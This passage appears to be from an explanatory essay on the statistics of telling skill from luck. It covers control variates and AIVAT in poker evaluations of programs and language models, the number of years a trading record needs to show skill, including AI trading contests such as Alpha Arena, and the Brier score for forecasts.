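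Most of that noise comes from the colour of the card, since a red card is worth 10 more than the average and a black card 10 less. An evaluator can subtract 10 from every result with a red card and add 10 to every result with a black one. The corrected result is then 6 or −4, whatever the colour. Its average is still +1, but its standard deviation is only 5, so by the rule the evaluator needs 196 rounds.

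Statisticians call the colour a control variate. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula:

corrected result = v − c × (w − ω),

where v is the actual result, w is some measure of luck that goes along with it, ω is the known average of w, and c is a constant. In the toy game, w is +10 for red and −10 for black, ω is 0, and c is 1. The best choice of c is the covariance of v and w divided by the variance of w. It reduces the variance to 1 − r² times its original size, where r is the correlation between v and w. Here r² is 0.8, so the evaluator needs a fifth as many rounds. Cutting the number to a tenth would take a correlation of about 0.95.

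Valuing the cards wrongly makes the corrected results noisier but doesn't bias them, because red and black are equally likely and the additions and subtractions cancel on average. Someone who thinks the colour is worth only 6 either way will get corrected results of 10, 0, 2 and −8. These still average +1, and the rule gives 321 rounds. Someone who has the colours backwards, and adds 10 for red and subtracts 10 for black, gets 26, 16, −14 and −24. These also average +1, but the test now needs about 3,300 rounds, far more than with no correction.

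### Playing the same cards twice

Duplicate deals remove some card luck without any valuation. Two teammates play the same deals against the same program in separate rooms, and each holds the cards that the program holds in the other room. In Ganzfried's example, one human has a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the program has the aces against the teammate's kings and wins $10,000. The program got more out of the same advantage, although the first result alone looks like good play by the human. This is the paired comparison from the previous section, with deals in place of exam questions.

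The Claudico match used duplicate deals, with Doug Polk paired with Jason Les and Dong Kim with Bjorn Li. The university's announcement listed the four individual results, ranging from a win of 529,033 chips for Li to a loss of 80,482 for Les. These are weak evidence of who played best, because card luck cancels only when the results of a pair are combined. Li and Kim together won 15.0 big blinds per 100 hands, and Polk and Les won 3.3.

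Duplicate deals still leave a lot of noise, because players at the two tables bet differently. A hand that ends with an early fold at one table may have players betting all their chips at the other. Even with duplicate deals, the 80,000 hands against Claudico left a standard error of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Duplicate matches can also be much too short to show who plays better. In 2008 a program called Polaris, playing hold'em with fixed bet sizes, won three matches against professionals, lost two and tied one. Its matches the year before had lasted 500 hands each. If each of the five decided matches had been a coin toss, Polaris would have had a 50% chance of winning at least three.

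### Correcting for cards, actions and hidden hands

Burch and colleagues introduced AIVAT, a method that applies control variates at each point in a hand where chance enters. It needs a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates a player's expected winnings from any situation.

The simplest correction adjusts for the luck of the cards. Suppose one card is still to come, and nine of the 44 cards left in the deck would complete a flush for player A. The value function gives A an expected result of +60 big blinds if the flush comes and −20 if it doesn't. The average over all 44 cards is −3.6. The evaluator therefore subtracts 63.6 from A's result if the flush comes and adds 16.4 if it misses.

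AIVAT treats a program's actions in the same way. Good poker players randomize, since an opponent can exploit someone who always bluffs with the same hands. Suppose a program bets with a certain hand 30% of the time and checks otherwise, and the value function estimates that betting is worth +6 and checking −4. The weighted average is −1. When the program bets, the evaluator subtracts 7, and when it checks, the evaluator adds 3. The evaluator must know the player's probabilities, so in practice this works only for programs, not people.

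The remaining correction is for the program's private cards. The opponent can't see them, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. The evaluator can therefore average the results over all the cards the program could have held while betting as it did, weighting each result by how likely those cards were.

Burch and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected result unchanged for any value function fixed in advance. As in the toy game, this is because each correction for a card or an action is an average minus the value of what happened, so it averages zero when the probabilities are right. They point out that players therefore can't improve their expected score by changing their play to suit the scoring method.

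AIVAT removes more noise when its value function is more accurate. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve, the value function was nearly perfect, and AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% using one player's strategy. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the value function fitted the play less well, and the reductions were between 48% and 75%. Full no-limit hold'em is too large to solve, so the AIVAT paper used a rough value function from a much smaller version of the game. The standard deviations in this table come from that paper, converted to big blinds, and the numbers of hands follow from the sample-size rule.

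| Correction | Standard deviation per 100 hands | Hands needed to detect 5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 530,000 |
| Cards only | 106 | 360,000 |
| Cards, and averaging over the hands the program could have held | 80 | 200,000 |
| AIVAT | 40 | 51,000 |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2. The number of hands needed to show who plays better is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten.

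### How Pluribus lost chips and still came out ahead

In one 2019 experiment, Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against professionals, five at a time from a group of 13. Kim and Sandholm report that it finished behind, with a win rate of −7.0 bb/100 and a standard error of 8.8. But because its developers knew the probabilities with which it chose its actions, they could apply AIVAT, which gave a win rate of +4.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.5.

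These figures are compatible, because a player with a true edge of 4.8 bb/100 would do as badly as Pluribus did, or worse, in about 9% of such experiments. The correction cut the standard error by a factor of 3.5, so the 10,000 corrected hands gave as precise an estimate as about 124,000 uncorrected ones would have.

The corrected result was 1.92 standard errors above zero, which is still not overwhelming. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the program won, gives a p-value of about 0.03. A two-sided test gives about 0.055, just missing the usual threshold. Kim and Sandholm say that evaluators usually use the one-sided version. By that standard the humans' win over Claudico would probably have been significant too, so the "tie" in 2015 and the victory in 2019 rested on evidence of similar strength. As further evidence for Pluribus, Carnegie Mellon University reported that it beat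 two leading professionals who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it.

News reports can easily confuse actual winnings with luck-adjusted winnings. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Pluribus "raked in" about $480 per 100 hands from the professionals. That figure matches its luck-adjusted win rate at a big blind of $100, but Pluribus actually lost chips.

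### Choosing the value function after seeing the cards

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires the evaluator to choose the value function before seeing the results. Suppose 100 rounds of the toy game produce 55 red cards and 45 black ones. If the evaluator values red at +k and black at −k, the correction changes the player's average result by −0.1 × k. An evaluator who already knows the count can lower that average by 5 per round by choosing k = 50, or raise it by 5 by choosing k = −50.

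When the value function has only one adjustable number, this trick also makes the corrected results more scattered, which would weaken the evidence for the false conclusion. A function with thousands of adjustable numbers avoids this problem. Kim and Sandholm showed this on the 10,000 Pluribus hands by giving the function a separate adjustable value for every situation that arose and every alternative that might have followed.

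They first adjusted these values to make the corrected results as consistent as possible, which sounds reasonable. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100. Poker players regard a win rate of 10 bb/100 as immense, and the players at a table can't all win at once. Next they adjusted the values to support a chosen conclusion about one player at a time. For each of the 14, they "proved" both that the player had won and that the player had lost, with every p-value below 10⁻⁶³.

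Kim and Sandholm don't accuse anyone of doing this, and they say that the original Pluribus results were correct. They advise choosing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. An evaluator who has to learn the function from the same hands can split them, fitting it on one part and scoring the other. Kim and Sandholm did this ten times for their own method, so that no hand helped to fit the function that scored it.

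That method is for value functions that are more reliable in some situations than in others. It gives less weight to hands whose corrections rest on uncertain estimates. On the Pluribus hands, this lowered the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. However, the raw chip results already had a standard error of 8.8, and compared with them the saving is about 27%.

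Weighting can also introduce bias if the hands that get less weight tend to be unusually good or bad. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only 0.3 bb/100 for their main model, but at 8 bb/100 for two other models, which is larger than the standard error of 7.4 and most professionals' edge. They argue that each model should be unbiased under its own statistical assumptions, but the larger estimates suggest that those assumptions can fail on real poker hands.

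### Language models against a poker program

In March 2026, Provost and three colleagues used AIVAT to test language models at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that tries to play an unexploitable strategy. All four researchers work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker-study software, so the firm supplied the opponent, the scoring and the report.

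| Player | Chips won (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted score (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
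| A program that always folds or checks | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

The standard errors come from the paper's appendix because the main results use ± inconsistently. The main results list GPT-5.3 at −16 ± 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at −20.4 ± 8.6, and describe every ± as a standard deviation. Comparison with the appendix shows that the ± is one standard error for the GPT-5 models and 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% margin, for the others. Taken at face value, the figures make the Claude scores look about twice as uncertain as they are.

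GPT-5.4 finished 29.1 bb/100 ahead of GTO Wizard AI in chips. Averaging over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this lead to 5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for lucky actions by the opponent turns it into a loss of 17.8 bb/100. Without the correction, GPT-5.4 would seem to have beaten a far stronger program, and to be 55 bb/100 better than GPT-5.3.

With the correction, GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 bb/100, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8, so the results can't show which model plays better. If 1.8 were the true gap, an evaluator would need about 280,000 corrected hands from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would cost about $165,000 at the prices Provost and colleagues paid. The test also can't separate GPT-5.3 from either Claude model, or Grok 4 from the program that always folds.

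Larger differences are clear. GPT-5.3 is nearly four standard errors ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and about nine ahead of GPT-4. These results are from March 2026, and the company's public leaderboard accepts new entries.

The scores also don't show whether a player is too predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, even always playing rock, which would lose badly to any observant opponent. GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed strategy, so it doesn't punish this kind of predictability. Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably very exploitable, but luck-adjusted scores against GTO Wizard AI can't show how exploitable, even after a million hands.

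### Arenas that count chips

Having language models play one another and ranking them by chips is cheaper. Suppose that an arena is the size of the Vals AI contest mentioned earlier, with 17 models and 20,000 hands, that each model plays every hand, and that the evaluator makes no correction for luck. With a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), each win rate has a standard error of about 9 bb/100. Two models must then differ by about 36 bb/100 for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the standard deviation of 88 bb/100 that the Pluribus results imply for six-player tables, the required difference is still about 25 bb/100. For comparison, the top five entries in the GTO Wizard test are within 7 bb/100 of each other.

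Results also depend on the choice of opponents, and playing more hands doesn't fix that. A model can finish first by taking chips from the weakest players faster than its rivals do, and still lose to those rivals one-on-one.

Organizers of such arenas could easily remove some of the luck. If each hand starts with a fresh context, a language model can play the same deal from every seat without remembering it, so duplicate deals don't require a second player of equal skill. Correcting for the luck of the cards requires only a value function and the composition of the deck. For the larger gains from AIVAT, the evaluator must also know a player's action probabilities, which a model doesn't provide if it reports only its chosen action.

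### Where the subtraction stops working

How much luck can be subtracted depends on which probabilities are known. Kim and Sandholm worked from the published Pluribus hands, so they knew the probabilities of the cards but not those of Pluribus's actions. An established correction for cards alone gave them a standard error of 8.5 bb/100, barely below the 8.8 of the uncorrected results. Pluribus's developers knew both sets of probabilities and got a standard error of 2.5 from the same 10,000 hands.

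Using the wrong probabilities is worse than having none, because it creates a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose the deck in the toy game is 60% red, but the evaluator believes it is half red. The player's true average is a win of 3 per round. The evaluator subtracts 10 for each red card and adds 10 for each black one, but these corrections no longer cancel out. They lower the average by 2, so it settles at 1, and after a million rounds the evaluator will be almost certain of the wrong answer. Poker avoids this problem because everyone knows what is in the deck.

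## Why does a trading record take so long to prove skill?

Nobody knows the true probabilities of next year's share prices, so an evaluator can't correct a trader's results for each chance event, as AIVAT does for the cards in poker. Most of the luck has to average out over time. The time needed depends mainly on the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate (what Treasury bills earn, for example) divided by the standard deviation of that return, usually expressed per year.

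### From a ratio to a number of years

Suppose a trader earns μ a year above the risk-free rate on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The true Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. After Y independent years, the measured average return has a standard error of σ/√Y. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the record is from zero:

t = average return ÷ (σ/√Y) ≈ measured Sharpe ratio × √Y.

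A trader who beats cash by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The trader's t-statistic will on average reach 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after (1.96/0.5)² years, or about 15. Half of all traders this good would fail the test at that point. For an 80% chance of passing, the trader needs (2.80/0.5)² years, or about 31.

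| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 1.96 | Years for 80% power | Chance of trailing cash after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 87 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 19% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | under 0.1% |

Measuring returns every day instead of every year doesn't shorten the wait. With 252 trading days in a year, the average daily return is 1/252 of the annual one, but the daily standard deviation is 1/√252 of the annual one. A yearly ratio of 0.5 therefore becomes a daily ratio of about 0.03. By the sample-size rule, that requires about 7,900 days, which is still 31 years. Daily data give a much better estimate of how volatile a strategy is, but hardly improve the estimate of its average return.

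The same formula gives the uncertainty of the ratio, about 1/√Y. One year of returns should therefore give a 95% range 3.9 units wide, enough to include both a terrible trader and a brilliant one. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) resampled the daily returns of 26 AI trading runs and found a median width of 3.9.

All this assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed how to correct for returns that are correlated. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further month, the variance of a long-run average is 1.5 times what the usual formula gives. An apparent Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is then really about 0.41, and the 31 years become 47. This often happens in funds whose assets rarely trade, because their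 valuations catch up with the market slowly and make the returns look smooth. Lo found that serial correlation could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. Correcting that error multiplies the years needed by 2.7. Negative correlation between successive returns reduces the years needed.

Changing markets are harder to deal with. Lo's more general formulas allow for returns that depend on one another, but they still need the long-run behaviour of the returns to stay the same. An edge may instead disappear as competitors copy it. Suppose a trader has a true ratio of 0.5 for ten years and no edge afterwards. The t-statistic averages 1.6 at the end of the tenth year, and by the twentieth it has fallen to 1.1. Waiting longer makes the evidence for this trader weaker, although the skill was real while it lasted. (The arithmetic also fails for strategies that earn small,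 steady gains until a rare large loss, because the measured standard deviation is too low until the loss comes.)

### Subtracting the market

A positive Sharpe ratio doesn't show skill at choosing investments, since an index fund usually has one over long periods. Analysts therefore try to subtract what a trader earned by simply being exposed to the market. They use a factor regression, which in its simplest form is

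trader's return above cash = α + β × (market's return above cash) + noise.

Beta (β) measures how strongly a trader's returns move with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return left after subtracting the part due to market exposure. If a trader keeps half their money in shares and has a beta of 0.5, and the market beats cash by 20%, then market exposure accounts for 10 percentage points of the trader's return. If the trader beat cash by 12%, their alpha is 2%. Analysts usually add factors for common styles, such as a preference for small companies or recent winners.

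This regression closely resembles the control variates used in poker, with the market's return as the measure of luck. But a poker evaluator knows the average value of the next card and subtracts only the difference between the card dealt and that average. Nobody knows the market's true average return, so the regression subtracts everything the exposure earned, whether or not it came from luck. Alpha therefore measures only whether the trader did better than someone who held the same exposures through cheap index funds.

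The regression also does not remove the luck in individual shares' returns. If the factors explain two-thirds of the variance of a trader's returns, an evaluator needs about a third as many years to detect an alpha of a given size. This threefold reduction is useful but much smaller than AIVAT's tenfold reduction. The usual regression assumes a constant beta, so when a trader moves in and out of the market, some of the gain or loss from that timing ends up in alpha and looks like the result of choosing shares well or badly.

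### Thousands of mutual funds

An evaluator with thousands of records can check whether they contain more good results than luck would produce, even if no single record is long enough to prove skill. Fama and French (2010) did this in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, using monthly returns from 1984 to 2006 for 3,156 actively managed American share funds.

They first estimated each fund's alpha by factor regression and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns. This created an artificial history in which every fund kept its exposures and volatility but had a true alpha of zero. They then drew months at random from this history, with repeats allowed, to build a new record of the original length, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. They repeated this 10,000 times, each time using the same months for all the funds so that funds holding similar shares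 were lucky or unlucky together, as they are in reality.

The simulated t-statistics show what luck alone would produce, and Fama and French compared them with the real ones. After fees, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones almost everywhere in the ranking, and the two roughly matched only near the very top. Few funds, then, had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the fees back, they found some evidence of true skill at the top and of negative skill at the bottom.

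An investor can do little with that evidence, because the skilled funds at the top are mixed with lucky ones whose true alpha is negative. Fama and French estimated that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. Suppose a fund's true alpha is one standard deviation above average, and its returns have a standard deviation of 5% a year after the regression removes its exposures. The fund would need a 125-year record to have an 80% chance of showing that skill.

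### Two weeks in Alpha Arena

The best-known trading contest for AI models lasted just over two weeks. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange. The models received prices and other market data but no news, and made a decision every two or three minutes. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader use borrowed money to bet on whether a price will rise or fall.

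A two-week contest can detect only an extremely large edge. A true Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be outstanding for a fund, gives an average t-statistic of 0.4 over that period. An average of 1.96 would require a ratio of about 10.

Borrowing made the balances swing widely. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about $10,300 in its account, bought $67,000 worth of bitcoin. The price rose less than 3% and reached Claude's target, which added about 18% to the account in under 16 hours. A similar fall would have triggered an automatic sale at a loss of about 10%.

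Around 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. Ross's *Zero alpha* (2025) describes a simulation of traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of these traders made at least as much as the leading model had.

One random trader would have a 10% chance of doing as well as the leader, but the leader was the best of six. If six random traders had independent results, the chance that at least one would do as well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because traders in the same six coins share much of their luck, but it was still unremarkable for the leader to have doubled the starting money.

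Then the market turned. The contest ended on 3 November, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, and Qwen won after moving ahead at the very end. ForkLog gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

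Nof1, the organiser, wrote that "early successes may be the result of luck", and listed the small sample, the short period and the influence of the prompt among the contest's flaws.

In late November Nof1 moved on to American technology shares, entering eight models in four contests. One contest gave the models news and a memory, another told them to protect their capital, a third showed them their rivals' results, and the last let them borrow heavily. According to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished in 2026, only six of the 32 results were profits. Together the models lost about a third of their money.

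If each result were an independent coin toss, six or fewer profits out of 32 would happen only about three times in 10,000. But the models traded the same kind of shares during the same short season, so one bad week could have hurt most of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between results, 32 results carry about as much information as three independent ones. Longer lists of contests have a similar weakness. The same article cites the blog Flat Circle, which looked at 11 trading arenas and found that every arena had at least one profitable model, while the median model made money in only two. When many models compete, at least one is likely to make a profit by chance.

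### Losses that don't need a long record

Large losses can be informative even after two weeks, at least when they come from trading too much, because trading costs involve much less luck than prices do. Suppose an agent takes positions worth five times its account, and each purchase and later sale together cost 0.1% of the position. Every completed trade then costs 0.5% of the account. After 100 trades, costs alone have consumed 39% of the money, whichever way prices moved. An evaluator can read those costs directly from the account, without any statistical test. The agent needed an enormous edge just to break even, and nothing in a short record suggests that it had one.

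The later contests had large differences of this kind. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and produced the best of all 32 results. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions. That difference in behaviour is far too large to dismiss as noise in prices, but it doesn't show that Grok chose better shares. Each model ran only once, so we can't tell how consistently it would trade this way.

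The size of a loss doesn't reliably show its cause. In Nof1's first contest, Gemini traded most often and lost 46% of its money, which is consistent with overtrading. But Grok 4 lost more, 58%, although it had held its positions longest in the trial runs before the contest. An evaluator has to separate trading costs from gains and losses on price before blaming either. Nof1 argues that at this trading speed good reasoning tends to show up in results, while overtrading and poor risk control show up in costs and in falls in account value from its peak. Nof1 is right about costs, but two weeks is much too short for results to show good reasoning.

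### Ninety-one runs through three markets

Wang built a more careful test, rta-bench-1, from three periods of the American share market: the bear market of 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and the rising market from January to November 2026. An agent started each period with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it made decisions using prices, market indicators and headlines. Its orders went through at the next morning's opening price, with realistic costs.

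Six small and mid-size models made 91 runs in total. Some runs showed the models real company names and dates, while others, which Wang calls blind, showed them aliases and day numbers. The table shows the average results of the blind runs, with the annual alpha in brackets, next to an index fund and a simple rule that follows price trends.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
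|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (+3.5) | −3.7% (−3.0) | +0.9% (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (−1.6) | −8.4% (−8.9) | +13.7% (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (−1.2) | −5.3% (−1.0) | +16.9% (−2.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (+1.8) | +0.4% (−0.5) | +25.4% (+3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (−3.2) | +1.4% (0.0) | +7.4% (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (−8.7) | −1.6% (+2.7) | +10.6% (+7.7) |
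| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

In 2022 every model beat the index fund by a wide margin because the agents held, on average, less than half their money in shares and so lost less when shares fell. Someone looking only at returns might have mistaken this for skill. In the factor regression, exposure to the market and to styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return across all 91 runs, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

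An alpha from a single period is weak evidence of skill. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the six models, had the highest alpha in 2020 and the lowest in 2026. It made between 1 and 20 decisions per run and usually bought one share and kept it.

The lack of a significant alpha is weaker evidence against skill than it seems, because even a skilled agent had little chance of producing one in a single run. The median standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would be exceptional among fund managers, but its alpha would be statistically significant in only about one run in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true alpha of 3%, an evaluator would need (2.80 × 7.2/3)², or about 45, years of results.

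Wang rightly gives more weight to the average of all the runs, which was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to +0.1%. These agents as a group therefore probably had no worthwhile edge. But the true uncertainty is probably larger than that range, which comes from resampling 18 combinations of model and period as if they were independent. The data cover only three market periods, and models trading in the same period shared much of their luck. In the 2020 crash, for example, the agents on average cut their shares from 69% of their money at the market's peak in February to 14% at its low in March.

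The trend-following rule's success deserves similar caution, because Wang tested five textbook rules and the other four all trailed the index fund in 2026. No one could have known which of the five to prefer before seeing the results.

### More seeds, but the same market

Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their seed, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In this benchmark the seed fixes the companies' aliases, not the model's own randomness. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by about as much (5.4 points), though small code changes contributed to that.

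If the returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. By the rule for comparing two agents, five runs of each model could detect a difference of 8.7 points, and about 83 runs of each could detect a difference of 2 points. Computers can complete these runs in days. But the runs would show only which model tends to earn more in the 2026 market, which is a single sample of market conditions.

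Suppose the 7.2% standard error for a year's alpha combines 6 points from market luck and 4 points from the model's randomness. (Their squares add up to 52, which is about 7.2 squared.) Running the model with more random seeds reduces only the error from the model's randomness.

| Evidence | Standard error of alpha |
|---|---|
| One year, one seed | 7.2% |
| One year, 4 seeds | 6.3% |
| One year, 100 seeds | 6.0% |
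| Four separate years, one seed each | 3.6% |

Testing a trading model over four years with one random seed gives far more evidence of skill than testing it over one year with a hundred seeds. An evaluator who reports the spread between seeds as the whole uncertainty leaves out the luck of which year was tested, like someone who judges a poker player by having them replay one deal a hundred times.

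Testing the agents on the past can't reliably supply the extra years, because language models have read about the past. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Showing the model real company names didn't improve its forecasts in this test, so its memory may have little effect here, but an evaluator can't assume that for every agent. Only the years after a model's training are certain to avoid this problem, and developers replace models long before 45 such years have passed.

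Old data can also contain errors that more of it won't average out. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade over 444 trades. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market closed, so the rule traded on them at prices from before the news. When he used the real publication times and the next available price, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade.

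### Why 9,101 trades are not 9,101 trials

The record covers few years, but the agents in the 91 runs made 9,101 purchases and sales. Over the five trading days after a decision, their choices did 0.10% worse than the index fund on average, with a 95% range from −0.30% to +0.09%. Because that range includes zero, even this many trades do not establish whether the agents' choices were better or worse than the fund.

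Wang also compared each decision with chance by replacing the chosen share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. This works like a duplicate deal in poker, because the random share faces the same market and industry news. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the real agents ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while luck alone would put four or five in each group. The shares the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days, so selling them was, if anything, a mistake.

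This test is more sensitive than a comparison of yearly returns, but its 9,101 decisions aren't independent. All the agents decided after every fifth trading day, and the three periods total 721 trading days, so the decisions fall on only about 144 dates. Each date has an average of about 63 decisions, often involving the same shares. Wang therefore groups decisions by date when calculating his t-statistics.

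To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a large company's five-day return, compared with the index, has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 9,101 independent decisions, the standard error would be 0.04 points. The range Wang reports implies about 0.10, the standard error for 1,600 independent decisions. The overlap was more extreme in the first Alpha Arena contest, where Claude decided 443 times in a row to keep the bitcoin position described above, so the results of all 443 decisions depended on luck in the same price.

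Traders who make many independent bets can prove their skill sooner. If a portfolio has 100 equal, uncorrelated positions, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the portfolio's ratio is 0.2 × √100 = 2, and two years are enough for 80% power. If the positions have a correlation of only 0.05, the portfolio's ratio falls to 0.8 and the time needed rises to almost 12 years.

Behaviour is much easier to measure than profit. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. The share of money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 points, but it was unclear whether the rule raised or lowered the return (95% range −19.4 to +4.5 points). In another experiment, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points, with a range from −3.4 to +2.7, so any benefit the agents got from reading the news was too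 small to detect.

### The strategies that nobody reports

The calculations so far also assume that the researcher tested one strategy. Most researchers try many prompts, models and settings, and publish the one that did best. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 18 studies of AI trading for this problem. Among the 16 studies where it was relevant, they found none that had corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. They chose the 18 studies to cover different designs, so this doesn't show how common the problem is across the field.

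One of the studies, of a system called FinMem, chose the system's attitude to risk by comparing cumulative returns during the test period itself. It also ran five repeated trials and a significance test. The repeated trials measure how much the chosen version varies from run to run, but they can't remove the advantage it gained from being chosen on the same data.

Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test that lasted a year. Xu and colleagues also cite a one-year reproduction of another system, TradingAgents, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. If those were the true ratios, showing an edge with 80% power would take 42 years before costs and 162 years after.

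Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It replaces the question of whether a strategy's ratio is above zero with the question of whether it is above S₀, the ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach. S₀ equals the standard deviation of the ratios across all the strategies tried, multiplied by a number that grows slowly with N. The deflated ratio is then a probability:

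DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)].

S is the measured ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. The second square root adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. A strategy with occasional large losses has negative skewness, which increases the denominator and weakens the evidence.

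In the review's example, a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings each, for 12 configurations in all. Suppose each has one year of daily returns, none has any skill, and their results are independent. Their yearly Sharpe ratios will have a standard deviation of about 1, and the expected best ratio, by the formula, is 1.67. If the researcher reports a best ratio of 2, the ordinary calculation gives 98%. After deflation, that ratio is only 0.33 standard errors above the 1.67 benchmark, and the DSR is about 63%.

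The number of trials depends on how the researcher chose the result. If the researcher ran each of the 12 configurations five times and compared their averages, there are still 12 trials, but there are 60 if the researcher picked the best single run. If those 60 trials are independent, S₀ rises to 2.35 and the DSR of the same result falls to about 36%.

The candidates aren't independent, since twelve versions of one prompt will often buy the same shares. Treating them as twelve separate trials would usually correct too much, so the calculation needs an estimate of the effective number of trials. It also needs the spread of the ratios and the shape of the chosen strategy's returns. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can recover these from the tables of averages the studies published. A log of every attempt would supply most of this information, but only if the researcher started it before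 the search.

A researcher who settles on one configuration and then tests it on later data does not need to count attempts. But the record starts again from zero, so it still takes about 31 years to prove skill for a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5.

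## How many resolved forecasts does it take to rank forecasters?

A forecaster who states a probability for each of several hundred questions gives an evaluator more information than a trader, who reveals beliefs only through what they buy and how much they stake. The questions may also all resolve within a year. Forecasting is therefore one of the few fields where people can build a record long enough to show skill, but most published records are still too short for the comparisons people want to make with them.

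### Scoring a probability

Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 60%. An evaluator who checks only whether each forecaster picked the right side will give both the same mark whatever happens, even over a million such questions. To rank them, the evaluator needs a score that uses the probabilities they gave.

Evaluators usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They average it over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

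This score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

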